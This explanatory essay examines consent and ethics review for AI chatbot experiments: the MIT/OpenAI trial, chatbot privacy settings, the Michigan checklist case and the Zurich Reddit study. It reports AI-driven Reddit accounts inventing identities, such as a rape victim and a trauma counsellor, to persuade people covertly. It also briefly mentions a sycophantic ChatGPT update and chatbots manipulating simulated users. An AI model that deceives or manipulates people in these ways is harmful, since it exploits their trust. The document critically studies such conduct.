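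The researchers gave each participant a ChatGPT account and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive "engaging" voice. They also randomly assigned the conversation topic, which could be personal, non-personal or the participant's own choice. This produced nine groups averaging 109 people each.

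Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 (39 percent) completed the study. The researchers excluded people who, for example, missed three days in a row or barely used the chatbot. If people who felt worse were more likely to drop out, the results understate the harm.

The table shows estimated differences in participants' final scores, adjusted for their earlier scores, age, gender and the other factors listed. Higher scores are worse on all three scales.

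| Comparison | Loneliness (1–4) | Emotional dependence (1–5) | Problematic use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice, compared with text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics, compared with free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| One standard deviation more daily use | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

These differences are small. The voices did slightly better than text at average use, but their advantage shrank or reversed among people who talked longer, especially with the neutral voice. Heavier users also socialised less with other people. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have led people to talk more rather than the reverse. People used the engaging voice longest, averaging 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for text.

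Overall, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks, but they socialised less. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, so they could not rule out other causes, such as the holidays.

The study protected participants more than Koko did. Only adults could join, the consent form and every survey listed sources of mental health support, and the researchers watched for extreme use, though they found none. OpenAI removed identifying details that participants had accidentally disclosed before it passed conversations to MIT. These measures mattered because the study gave some people a chatbot designed to engage them emotionally.

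This approach also meant the study could show little about people who choose to confide in a chatbot for hours. Its participants were paid volunteers following daily instructions, and they averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely above the required minimum. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes.

### OpenAI's analysis of ordinary traffic

To study natural use, OpenAI also analysed the conversations of people who had not joined the trial. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, report that a language model made about 36 million classifications of more than 3 million conversations by answering set questions about each one, such as whether the chatbot had called the user by a pet name. The researchers also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice feature over three months.

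Most of these heavy users rarely showed the emotional signs the researchers were looking for, but a small number in the top tenth showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would hide this group, much as it could have hidden the simulated users whom a chatbot learned to manipulate.

OpenAI also invited users to answer 11 questions in an optional pop-up and received 4,076 responses. Classifying their conversations did not require a similar opt-in. The paper's main text mentions IRB approval and explicit consent only for the trial. For the traffic analysis, Phang and colleagues described privacy protections. No person read the conversations, and the researchers kept only the labels, although these remained linked to internal user identifiers.

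The traffic analysis was research in the ordinary sense, because it sought general findings about emotional reliance on chatbots. Its users would count as human subjects under the Common Rule if the researchers could readily identify them. The link to accounts suggests they could, and it also makes the exemption for secondary research harder to use. But the analysis changed nothing that users received, so its main risk was to their privacy. That makes having software do the reading a better defence here than it was for Facebook, which had altered people's feeds. With good security, a board could reasonably have found the risk minimal and waived consent.

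Phang and colleagues wrote that users of the platform should be told about any experiment relating to emotional well-being and should opt in to it. About a month after the papers appeared, OpenAI released the April update, which it had A/B tested on ordinary users. Changing a chatbot's manner can affect a lonely person even when the company is testing only user preference, as OpenAI could say it was. If companies have to ask users only when they measure well-being, they can avoid asking by not looking for harm.

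### Should a plan to publish trigger review?

The Common Rule's definition of research does not mention publication, which matters only as evidence of what the researchers were seeking. Morris nevertheless gave the lack of a plan to publish as one reason Koko didn't need consent. That companies seek review when they intend to publish is also too easy an explanation for why OpenAI treated these tests differently.

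One can reasonably argue that publication should trigger review. Customers expect a company to try to improve its service, but they may not expect it to use their distress to answer a scientific question for others. Publication is also easy to observe, whereas outsiders can rarely tell what a company privately hoped to learn, and journals can refuse studies that lack approval.

By the time a study is published, the people in it have already faced most of its risks. Suppose two companies each test the same chatbot on 4,000 distressed people, and each test makes four of them seriously worse. If only one company publishes, its results might help other services avoid the same mistake, but a publication rule would require approval only for that company's test. The rule would discourage publishing without protecting anyone in the other test.

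Publishing carries some risk of its own, because a quotation may identify someone or a finding may stigmatise a group. That is a good reason to check a paper and its data before release, but it doesn't justify reviewing the experiment only when its results will be published.

Koko's experience shows how criticism can discourage companies from disclosing their experiments. Morris said he had posted the results to be open about the technology and to temper enthusiasm for replacing therapists with GPT-3. After the criticism, he told Gizmodo that he "shouldn't have tried discussing it on Twitter". If he had said nothing, the 4,000 people would have faced the same risks, and other services would have learned nothing from the test. Torous complained that failed experiments in digital mental health usually go unpublished.

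Publication doesn't predict very well which studies got reviewed. OpenAI published the traffic analysis in the same paper as a summary of the trial, yet the main text names a review board only for the trial. Koko's crisis study was also written up for other researchers, and Stony Brook decided that it did not need full review. Unlike the traffic analysis, the trial changed what people experienced and was run with help from university researchers. The first difference is a sensible reason for review. The second explains who had to follow which rules but doesn't affect a participant's risk.

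A plan to publish is therefore a poor test of whether people need protection. A better test is whether someone is deliberately changing the treatment of people who could be seriously harmed. That test would have covered both of Koko's experiments and the MIT trial, while the traffic analysis would have needed mainly a privacy check.

### Mollen's case for real-world testing, and its dangers

Joost Mollen, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, argues in *LLMs beyond the lab* (2025) that such experiments are needed because developers cannot learn everything important about a language model before people use it. Benchmarks, the standard tests of a model's abilities, mostly cover abilities that developers already know about. They may also fail to measure what they are meant to, such as fairness, and a good score may not carry over to a school or clinic. Forecasts don't solve this, because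 social effects are hard to predict and experts may concentrate on dramatic but unlikely dangers.

Language models make both problems worse. Their size makes their behaviour hard to explain, and a larger model may have abilities that a smaller one lacked. Researchers dispute whether such abilities "emerge" suddenly, but Mollen's argument depends only on the weaker claim that nobody knows a model's full range of abilities in advance.

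Testing in real settings can show how well a model works in a particular job, which of several models suits that job best, and what rules users need. It can also reveal moral problems before a wider release. If something goes wrong, a closely watched trial should harm fewer people than a full launch and be easier to correct.

The April update partly supports this, because it had passed OpenAI's automated tests. But even when real-world testing is needed, a company should do the available laboratory tests first.

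Mollen then examines the ethics of such research under four principles, which closely resemble those of the Belmont commission:

- **Avoiding harm.** Researchers may not know who has been affected, which makes it hard to help or compensate them. Those who merely pay for access to a model may also be unable to repair it.
- **Doing good.** Research that puts people at risk should have some social value. As AI research moves into companies, commercial interests increasingly decide which questions it asks.
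- **Respect for autonomy.** People may not know that they are in a study. Even if they do, they may be unable to avoid a system that their employer or a government office is testing, or to withdraw their data later.
- **Justice.** Researchers may choose places with weak oversight or people who know little about the risks. They can't give vulnerable people extra protection if they don't know who those people are, and the knowledge gained may stay inside the company.

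Morris cited Koko's lack of contact details for its users as evidence of privacy. This probably did protect users, but it would also have made it harder to find and follow up with anyone who had received a dangerous reply. The MIT researchers knew who their participants were and surveyed them every day, which somewhat reduced the participants' privacy.

Mollen is less convincing when he says that developers can't easily redesign language models after individual failures. That was true of Koko, which relied on another company's model and could do little more than switch it off. OpenAI, by contrast, restored an earlier version of ChatGPT in about a day, and Cursor changed its reward signals when Composer misbehaved. A board should ask whether the people running a test can fix or stop the system.

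### Uneven duties

The part of Mollen's argument most relevant to review is about the gap in duties between universities and other institutions. When the two work together, they can assign an activity to whichever has fewer duties, which Grimmelmann also feared when he wrote of "IRB laundering". The rules then fail to protect people, even though each institution may have followed the rules that applied to it.

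The Stony Brook decision fits this description closely. It doesn't prove anyone meant to avoid review, since Schleider said Koko had planned the study as an internal evaluation. But the effect on participants was the same whatever the motive. Collaboration can also raise standards. In the MIT trial, it brought a commercial product under a board's review, although the researchers could have divided the work as Koko and Stony Brook did.

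Mollen doesn't think extending university rules unchanged would be enough. He reports proposals to broaden research ethics to cover harms to communities and the environment, the period after a system is deployed, and data that researchers copy from existing sources. Review boards now concentrate on the individuals in a study, so each proposal would widen their work.

He sees two compatible ways forward. Governments could require approval and consent. This would give companies a firm reason to comply, but it might encourage box-ticking and would be hard to apply where nobody can identify the subjects. Training, independent advice and professional standards could also encourage researchers to think about the ethics themselves. That might produce more sincere effort, but people would be unprotected whenever a company ignored the advice or standards. In a case like Koko's, advice might well have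 been enough, since Morris said he wanted the industry to discuss whether such work should go through an IRB. Advice is less reliable when a company has strong commercial reasons to release a model that its own specialists doubt.

### Is every new technology a social experiment?

Mollen distinguishes deliberate research from the looser idea that introducing any new technology is an experiment on society. Philosophers and sociologists have used this idea since at least the 1980s to stress that nobody knows a technology's effects in advance and that society should learn from them. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, used "experiment" in a similarly broad sense when it called for a halt to training the most powerful models.

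Critics whom Mollen cites reply that the idea is irrelevant, or that it stretches the word "experiment" too far to be useful for analysis. If the first railways, a new dating app and Koko's test were all experiments, we can't use the label to decide which of them needed consent. We would still have to ask how dangerous each one was, whether people could avoid it, and what the people in charge were trying to learn, and once we knew that, calling the technology an experiment would add little.

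The narrower claim covers something a board can examine. In Koko's test, people decided to try a new tool on users and compare the results. They could have warned the users, chosen different ones, or set a stopping point. Nobody has that kind of control over the whole social effect of chatbots, which depends on millions of separate choices by companies and users.

Mollen's definition is still rather broad. He doesn't require a hypothesis, a control group or random assignment, and he counts monitoring a product after its release as real-world research. By that definition, almost any company that studies complaints about its chatbot is doing research, which makes the distinction he wants to draw less clear. His argument works best when someone changes what particular people receive in order to learn from the result.

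## Do chatbot privacy settings amount to informed consent?

The volunteers in the MIT trial agreed to join a four-week study that was described to them. Other chatbot users get a privacy setting, usually a switch that controls whether the company may train its models on their conversations. A user who finds and understands the switch has a real choice. But research consent requires more information than a privacy setting gives, and it covers what researchers do to people as well as what they do with people's data.

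### How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ask

Anthropic used to train its chatbot, Claude, on users' conversations only if they had turned that setting on. In August 2025, it switched to training on them unless the user objects (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* presented the change as giving users a choice. Existing users had until October 8, 2025 to decide, after which they could not use Claude without choosing. According to an article on Techyes, the pop-up had a large "Accept" button and, in smaller print, a training switch already set to "On". Users who clicked "Accept" without changing the switch therefore agreed to training. Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* reported the same default for new accounts.

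OpenAI trains on personal accounts by default, and its *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains how to turn this off without losing saved chats. According to OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, last updated in May 2026, the company removes deleted chats within 30 days unless it has already stripped their identifying details and unlinked them from the user's account.

According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, from October 2026, a single setting called "Keep activity" both saves a user's chats with the Gemini chatbot and lets Google train on them. Google turns the setting on by default for adults and lists the connected services that stop working when it is off.

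| | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the setting | "Help Improve our AI models" | "Improve the model for everyone" | "Keep activity" |
| Default | Preset to on, but users must confirm a choice | On | On for adults |
| How long the company keeps chats if the user agrees | Up to 5 years | Until the user deletes them, or longer if de-identified | 18 months unless the user changes it; up to 3 years for chats that reviewers have read |
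| How long if the user refuses | 30 days | Until the user deletes them | 72 hours |
| What refusing costs | No listed loss of features | No listed loss of features | Saved history and connections to Gmail, Maps, Spotify and other services |

All three companies make exceptions to a user's choice to opt out. The most important concerns the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. If someone who has opted out rates one reply, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Google collects the rating and the last 24 hours of chats, including any uploaded files. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* allows the company to keep a rated conversation for up to five years and to use it for training and for studying user behaviour. A user might reasonably think that a thumbs-down on one bad answer sends only that answer.

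OpenAI and Anthropic treat business customers differently from consumers. OpenAI doesn't train on data from business, enterprise or education accounts unless the organisation agrees, and Anthropic left its commercial plans out of the 2025 change. So both companies can operate without training on customer data by default when the customer has lawyers and bargaining power.

The companies' rules for minors also differ. Claude users must be at least 18, according to Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction*. OpenAI requires anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission to use its services, which are not meant for children under 13. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*, a parent who links accounts with a teenager can switch off training for the teenager, which implies that it is otherwise on. Google lets parents give younger children access to Gemini but doesn't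 offer "Keep activity" to those under 13. In research on children, a parent normally gives permission for the particular study, and the child also agrees if old enough. Permission to use ChatGPT is much broader, and a parent could easily give it without thinking about training.

### What users may not expect

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates, these six American developers account for nearly 90 percent of the US chatbot market. The researchers began with each company's main policy, followed its links, and opened an account with each chatbot to find documents they had missed. They then coded the documents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law.

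All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and four appeared to include children's chats. Some offered no way to opt out of training, and some kept chats indefinitely. A user who wanted to know what OpenAI did with a conversation had to read at least six policies.

The study covers what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. King and colleagues collected the main policies in May 2025, when Anthropic still asked users to opt in, so the count of six out of six fits Anthropic's later terms better.

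Even users who know their chats are used for training may assume that only software reads them. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts. Each prompt may include a whole conversation. The contractors summarise what the user wanted, then rate and criticise several possible replies. They don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of what the chatbot remembers about the user, which can include where the person lives. OpenAI uses software to remove personal details from the conversations, but acknowledges that the software misses some.

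One person who worked with the prompts doubted that users "would imagine some contractor somewhere" was analysing their conversations. Some of the prompts Cox saw support that impression, because their writers had asked ChatGPT not to share the contents. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review.

OpenAI discloses on a help page that authorised staff and outside providers may read chats to improve its models unless the user has opted out. The contractors were training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, a purpose many users would support. But the label on the opt-out switch is "Improve the model for everyone", with no mention of people reading chats.

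### The elements of research consent

Under the Common Rule, researchers must disclose a study's purpose, risks and benefits, as well as any alternatives that might be better for the participant. Kane (2026) notes in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* that participants in nearly all studies can revoke their consent at any time.

The switches explain the **purpose** of data use better than they explain the other elements of informed consent. Anyone who reads "Improve the model for everyone" learns roughly why OpenAI wants the chats. "Keep activity" is less clear because the name mentions storage, while only the explanation underneath mentions training. The full policies describe purposes much more vaguely. OpenAI lists "conduct research" among its uses of personal data and gives developing new features as the example. That tells users little more than the word "research"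 did in Facebook's old policy.

The labels fail on **foreseeable risks** because they mention only benefits. OpenAI and Google both warn users elsewhere not to enter information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, but someone who wants help with suicidal thoughts can't follow that advice and still have the conversation. The labels also omit the kind of harm that followed the April 2025 update, when training on users' approval helped make the model worse for other people.

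The **alternatives** element is partly met. ChatGPT and Gemini offer temporary chats and Claude offers incognito chats, none of which the companies use to improve their models. A user who wants to discuss an illness could open one for that conversation without changing their privacy settings. But the companies explain this on their help pages, while a consent form would have to explain it before the person decided.

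**Voluntariness** is harder to judge. Nobody has to agree, and users who refuse seem to lose little at Anthropic and OpenAI. They lose more at Google, where a user who wants Gemini to look things up in Gmail must also let Google train on the chats. A review board would probably ask why the first permission should depend on the second. The presets are a problem at all three companies, because when users leave a switch on, the company can't tell whether they agreed, never saw it or meant to change it later. Anthropic's forced choice is somewhat better than OpenAI's silent default, since every user had to get past the question, but the preset answer removes much of that advantage.

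A board probably wouldn't accept any of these switches alone as informed consent, even for training. In the European Union, Google's legal basis for improving its models with text chats is its "legitimate interests", and it relies on consent only for features such as training on voice recordings, which are off by default.

### Consenting to data use and consenting to an experiment

The training switch controls what a company does with a conversation afterwards, while an A/B test changes the conversation itself. Consent to one doesn't imply consent to the other, and people may have good reasons to accept only one. Someone might willingly share a year of spreadsheet questions for training but object to being randomly assigned a more flattering chatbot. Another person might not mind which version they get, provided that nobody reads what they write.

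ChatGPT's data controls cover training, memory, voice recordings, exports and advertising, but none of them lets a user avoid tests or stay on a particular version of the model. Opting out of training, as OpenAI now describes that setting, would not have kept anyone from receiving HH, the flattering version that the company tested on users in April 2025. Choosing a model by name would not have helped, because HH and the version it replaced were both GPT-4o. OpenAI could also have counted how often opted-out users came back. The opt-out applies to training on the content of chats, and the privacy policy separately allows the company to use activity records to improve its services.

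The largest gap between privacy settings and research consent is that the settings control how people's data is used but not what the system shows them. In most of the cases so far, including Facebook, Koko and the April update, the greater danger came from what people received, and even a perfect data setting would not have protected them from it.

### Why withdrawal is hard once a model has learned

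A user who changes their mind can stop future training but can't undo past training. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says that after a user turns the setting off, the company stops using both new and stored chats in future training runs, but the data stays in models it has already trained and in runs already under way. OpenAI promises only that it won't train on new conversations after an opt-out.

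Each batch of training examples slightly changes a very large number of a model's weights, and every later change starts from the altered weights. Training therefore doesn't store a conversation as a separate record that someone could later find and delete.

A model with a single weight shows why it is difficult to remove a person's data after training. Suppose the weight starts at 0 and each example moves it halfway towards the example's own value. Anna's example has the value 10 and moves the weight to 5. Ben's has the value 4 and moves it from 5 to 4.5. Anna then withdraws. Subtracting the 5 that her example added leaves −0.5, which is wrong because her example also changed the effect of Ben's. Without hers, his would have moved the weight from 0 to 2.

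The sure way to get 2 is to go back to the point before Anna's example and train again without it. For a large model, that could mean repeating weeks of expensive work every time someone withdrew. Researchers have proposed shortcuts, known as machine unlearning, but for large models these are mostly approximate, and it is hard to prove that they have removed everything. Continuous training makes removal harder. Cursor's model could learn from a programmer's morning session, an updated version could be in use by the afternoon, and later versions would build on that one.

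Regulators can impose a more drastic remedy. King and colleagues report that the Federal Trade Commission has required three companies that trained AI systems on personal information to delete both the data and the algorithms. But this is a penalty for misconduct, and ordinary users can't demand it.

Research participants can't always withdraw their data either. If they leave a study, their answers remain in any average the researchers have already published. One person's data usually has a tiny effect on a model's weights too, but a model that memorises something distinctive may repeat a private detail, which an average can't do. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* describes filtering sensitive data and training the model to reveal less of it. Those measures reduce the risk but don't restore the right to withdraw. A fair consent notice would tell people, before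 they agree, that they can't withdraw their data from a model already trained on it.

### Objections to asking every time

Asking users for research-style consent to each test would work poorly. If a company ran 300 small tests a year and included each user in a tenth of them, a user who spent two minutes reading each form would spend an hour a year on one app. King and colleagues cite an estimate that reading ordinary privacy policies would already take hundreds of hours, and people rarely read them. Most users would click through the consent forms too, so the company's record of their agreement would mean little. Kane, who wants to preserve informed consent in research, admits that long, jargon-filled forms have left research participants poorly informed for years.

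Refusals could also distort the results. A new version of a chatbot might harm 2 percent of isolated users and 0.1 percent of everyone else. If a tenth of users are isolated, the true average is 0.29 percent. But if half of the isolated users agree to the test and 90 percent of the others do, the average among participants is about 0.21 percent, and the company underestimates the harm by more than a quarter. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it makes the two groups of volunteers comparable to each other, not to the people who refused.

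The research rules address such problems by allowing consent to be waived, so a company that runs trivial tests without asking isn't necessarily falling below the academic standard. But at a university, someone other than the researcher has to decide that the conditions for a waiver are met and record why, while companies make that judgement themselves. Fatigue is a reason not to give users 30 consent forms a year, but it doesn't settle whether a company should ask once, or ask separately about the few tests that could hurt someone.

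### Broad consent, opt-outs and volunteers

Broad consent, a general permission to reuse identifiable data in future studies, is the nearest thing in the Common Rule to a training switch. Researchers must describe the kinds of research they may do, the data they may use and how long they may keep it, and must say if they won't tell the person about individual studies. Companies could meet most of these requirements with a page of plain text and a switch that is off by default. They would get less data, and they might reasonably worry that their models would improve more slowly. But broad consent covers only the use of data, so it could not authorise an A/B test, which changes what someone receives.

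Notice with an opt-out suits frequent, low-risk tests better. A company would announce that it compares versions, publish a list of recent tests, and add a second setting that keeps a user on the standard version. Few people would use this setting, so it would have little effect on the results, but it would also protect mainly the well informed. It would be a poor safeguard for a test of how a chatbot talks to people in crisis.

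Companies can ask for volunteers for those tests, as they already do for other purposes. Anthropic has a Trusted Tester Program whose members explicitly agree to training. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* records that in July 2026 the company added a description of the data it collects from people who choose to join its studies and interviews. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* notes that Anthropic may combine interview answers with other data from the person's account and lists model training among the purposes. Still, these volunteers know they are taking part, unlike people in an unannounced test.

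Testing only on volunteers gives a company a smaller and less typical sample of its users. Cox puts ChatGPT's users at more than 900 million. If one in a thousand volunteered, OpenAI would have 900,000 testers, enough to compare user satisfaction with two versions. But a serious harm that affects one user in 100,000 would produce only about nine cases even if every tester got the new version, and fewer if the people most at risk didn't volunteer. Volunteer testing is therefore best as a first stage, followed by close monitoring when the company extends the test to other users.

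## Two failures of ethics review: a hospital checklist and a Reddit experiment

Most of the tests described so far went ahead without full review by an ethics board, so they offer little evidence of how well boards do their work. Two other cases offer more. In 2007, federal officials faulted a Michigan hospital safety programme because no board had properly reviewed it as research, although dangerous infections had fallen sharply during the programme. In 2024, a university committee in Zurich reviewed a plan to test AI-written arguments on unsuspecting Reddit users, and the researchers then ran the test without following the committee's advice. The rules required too much in Michigan and too little in Zurich, so these cases don't support simply giving companies more of the same review.

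### The Michigan checklist

Intensive-care doctors often insert a catheter, a thin tube, into a large vein to deliver drugs and fluids. Bacteria can travel along the tube into the blood and cause an infection that can kill. In 2004, Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University and the Michigan Health & Hospital Association began trying to prevent these infections across Michigan. Doctors inserting a catheter had to wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with an antiseptic, use sterile drapes, gowns and gloves, and avoid the groin where possible. Staff also had to remove catheters that patients no longer needed. Infection Control Today's *Safer ICUs* describes such measures as cheap, low-tech and common-sense.

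The checklist was part of a wider programme. Each intensive-care unit formed a team with a senior manager, an infection-control specialist, a doctor and a nurse. The teams received coaching and could choose the order in which they made the changes. According to *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement*, the 103 units that completed the programme had 85 percent of Michigan's intensive-care beds.

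Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006) reported the results in *An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU*. They counted infections per 1,000 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day). The average rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, so at least half of the units then recorded no infections. Using a statistical model, they estimated a lasting reduction of 66 percent.

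The study had no control group, so it couldn't prove that the programme caused the fall. *Explaining Matching Michigan* notes that later research with controls, including a randomised trial in other hospitals, suggested that the effect was probably real.

### What the federal office objected to

Johns Hopkins had sent the project to its IRB, which declared it exempt as a study of existing records. After a reader of the published paper complained, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that enforces the Common Rule, investigated. In July 2007, OHRP (2007) found that the project was human subjects research that had to comply fully with the rule, and that Hopkins had not ensured proper review or consent. The subjects were the patients and the staff who treated them.

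OHRP took most of its evidence from the project's own documents. The application to the board stated hypotheses about reducing infections and deaths, the grant application was marked as human subjects research, and the paper referred to a "study intervention". The exemption for existing records could not apply because the hospitals collected the data after the board received the application.

Hopkins had argued that its part was exempt and that the hospitals were doing quality improvement (changing how an organisation works and checking whether the results get better). OHRP replied that quality improvement can also be research. Cornell's board later accepted a similar division of labour when it treated Facebook's emotion experiment as a dataset. Unlike Facebook's experiment, the Michigan project had federal funding, but OHRP's reasoning still counts against Cornell's because OHRP considered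 who had designed the intervention.

The hospital association told its members to suspend all activities connected with the project until boards had approved them, as OHRP acknowledged that November. On December 30, the surgeon and writer Atul Gawande called OHRP's decision "bizarre and dangerous" in the New York Times. OHRP replied that it had never prohibited hospitals from using the checklist to improve care (Relias Media, *Here's how the Johns Hopkins and OHRP controversy unfolded*). In the same statement, OHRP said the project was a study because its purpose was to find out whether the checklist reduced infections (Relias Media, *OHRP action shuts down quality improvement research in Michigan*).

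The later correspondence suggests that the hospitals had mainly stopped collecting data and surveying staff, although Gawande's readers could easily have thought that doctors had stopped using the checklist. The pause could still have hurt patients, because a unit that stops counting infections may not notice when its hygiene gets worse.

In February 2008, OHRP told the association that its hospitals were no longer doing human subjects research (OHRP, 2008). The checklist had become their standard practice, and Hopkins was receiving only de-identified data that the hospitals had collected for clinical purposes. OHRP had not withdrawn its earlier finding, although many people saw its new position as a reversal. The Hospitalist reported that OHRP's director thought nothing had really been reversed.

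The letter also said that the original project would likely have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of consent. A correct review would therefore probably have involved one experienced reviewer and no consent forms, and patients would have received the same care. OHRP was right about the regulation, but its finding doesn't appear to have protected any patients.

Review could have kept some hospitals out of the checklist project. In Relias Media's *Fallout from controversial OHRP decision regarding IC may confuse PIs, IRBs*, Pronovost warned that requiring approval at each site raised a social justice problem, because 40 percent of Michigan's hospitals were rural. Small hospitals are less likely to have their own review board.

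### Quality improvement or research?

If a hospital director had ordered every unit to use the checklist and never measured the result, no federal rule would have required an ethics board's approval. The Michigan programme became research because its organisers wanted to find out whether the checklist worked and tell other hospitals. Its patients faced the same risk as they would have under the director's order, or less, since somebody was counting the infections. Meyer makes the same complaint about A/B tests, which people distrust more than an untested change made without a comparison.

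The line between quality improvement and research does have a purpose. A doctor who only wants to cure a patient will change a treatment that isn't working, while a researcher may be tempted to keep to the plan to get a clean result. Review guards against that temptation, which is strong only when a study withholds something, adds a burden or fixes a treatment in advance. The Michigan programme did none of these to patients. Many company studies do fix the treatment in advance, because each randomly assigned user has to stay with one version for the comparison to work.

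Hospitals also have trouble telling local improvement projects from research. The Hospitalist's *Research Riddle* describes considerable confusion, even before the Michigan dispute, about when a project needed a review board and when patients had to consent. A project can start as a local improvement and become research when its results interest others. Cursor's training of its coding model poses the same difficulty.

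### Duties for a health system that learns

In *The Research-Treatment Distinction* (2013), the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Nancy Kass, with Pronovost and others, argue against using the line between research and treatment to decide what needs oversight. They say that whether an activity is called research is a poor guide to how risky it is. Ordinary care also exposes patients to treatments that nobody has properly compared, and some research adds no risk or burden.

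A companion article, *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System* (2013), describes a system that constantly studies its own care and uses the results to improve it. Faden, Kass and colleagues proposed seven obligations for everyone in such a system:

1. Respect patients' rights and dignity.
2. Respect clinicians' judgement.
3. Give each patient the best care.
4. Avoid imposing risks and burdens on patients that have nothing to do with their care.
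5. Reduce unfair inequalities in health.
6. Carry out activities that help the system learn.
7. Contribute to the shared purpose of improving care.

The last obligation falls on patients too. They benefit from what the system learned from earlier patients, so they should normally help it learn from them, though this doesn't oblige them to join every study.

Under this framework, a reviewer would ask how an activity affects the patient's care, choices and burdens, whatever its organisers call it. The Michigan programme does well on all three and would need little oversight. A trial that assigns patients to surgery or drugs would need explicit consent, because patients may care a great deal which they get. Comparisons of two common blood-pressure drugs fall between these cases, and Faden and her colleagues think a simpler consent process, or sometimes clear public notice, could be enough for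 them.

A critic can reply that somebody still has to decide which activities are low-risk, and that a hospital may judge its own projects too leniently. The framework also assumes a trustworthy system that tells patients what it is learning and uses the results for their benefit.

That assumption makes the framework hard to apply to AI companies. A chatbot company also learns continuously from the people it serves, and the framework would sensibly apply less scrutiny to a test of button colours than to a test on distressed users. But a company has no professional duty to give each user the best possible answer, and it may keep what it learns to itself. Users who pay for a chatbot, or who supply training data in return for free access, have a much weaker obligation to contribute than patients in a system that shares its findings.

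### Covert persuasion on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly 4 million members, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers connected with the University of Zurich used AI-powered accounts to post replies there without telling anyone. Their summary of the experiment, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), explained that earlier studies of AI persuasion had often relied on paid participants who knew researchers were observing them.

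Software filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. For each post, a language model drafted 16 replies, another model chose among them in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes. In the personalised condition, a separate model read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.

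| Who or what replied | Information behind the reply | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | The post and the guessed traits | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic AI | The post alone | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned AI | The post, plus training on earlier successful replies | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | Whatever they knew | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 AI comments and 137 deltas. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts, but more than half later disappeared from the forum, leaving 478 for analysis. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the percentages in the table are too high.

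Profiling people was the most intrusive part of the experiment, and it produced no detectable benefit. The personalised replies did 1.2 percentage points better than the generic ones, a difference well within the margin of error. The experiment also couldn't separate the effect of the arguments' quality from the effect of false credentials, because the model could invent a life story to support its argument.

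In *META*, an announcement to members, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed accounts that had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. One comment gave a first-person account of being sexually abused at 15 by an older woman. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm before it was posted, so they evidently didn't consider an invented history of sexual abuse harmful in itself.

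### Advice that the researchers could ignore

The ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences considered the plan in April 2024, as one of four studies in a project. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging". The committee recommended informing participants as much as possible and complying fully with Reddit's rules. Since r/changemyview bans undisclosed AI, the researchers had to get the moderators' permission or change the design to follow this advice. They did neither, but later told the moderators that the university's IRB had approved the study.

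The committee could not have forced them to comply, because its assessments were not legally binding. Swiss law requires binding approval for research on diseases and the human body, but not for a study of persuasion. According to Swissinfo, the university also said that the researchers alone were responsible, because the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the experiment. Zurich's data protection commissioner was unsure whether to investigate the university or individuals.

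According to the moderators, the committee had considered arguments based on people's values, but the researchers later switched to personalised arguments and arguments from a specially trained model without consulting it again. The US Common Rule would have required approval for that change if it had applied. The moderators also objected to a provision that let the researchers submit a group of studies before settling the details of each one.

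Both points matter for approving an AI company's updating procedure in advance, because the board has to say which changes would need a new decision. Starting to guess people's ethnicity and politics in order to persuade them clearly would.

In *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), an interview in Horizons, the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst set out what a committee should have checked. Some of her checks resemble the Common Rule's conditions for waiving consent: minimal risk, no workable alternative and an explanation afterwards. She would have asked whether the knowledge was valuable enough to justify going without consent, and would have let people withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission, just as researchers need a school's permission to study its pupils.

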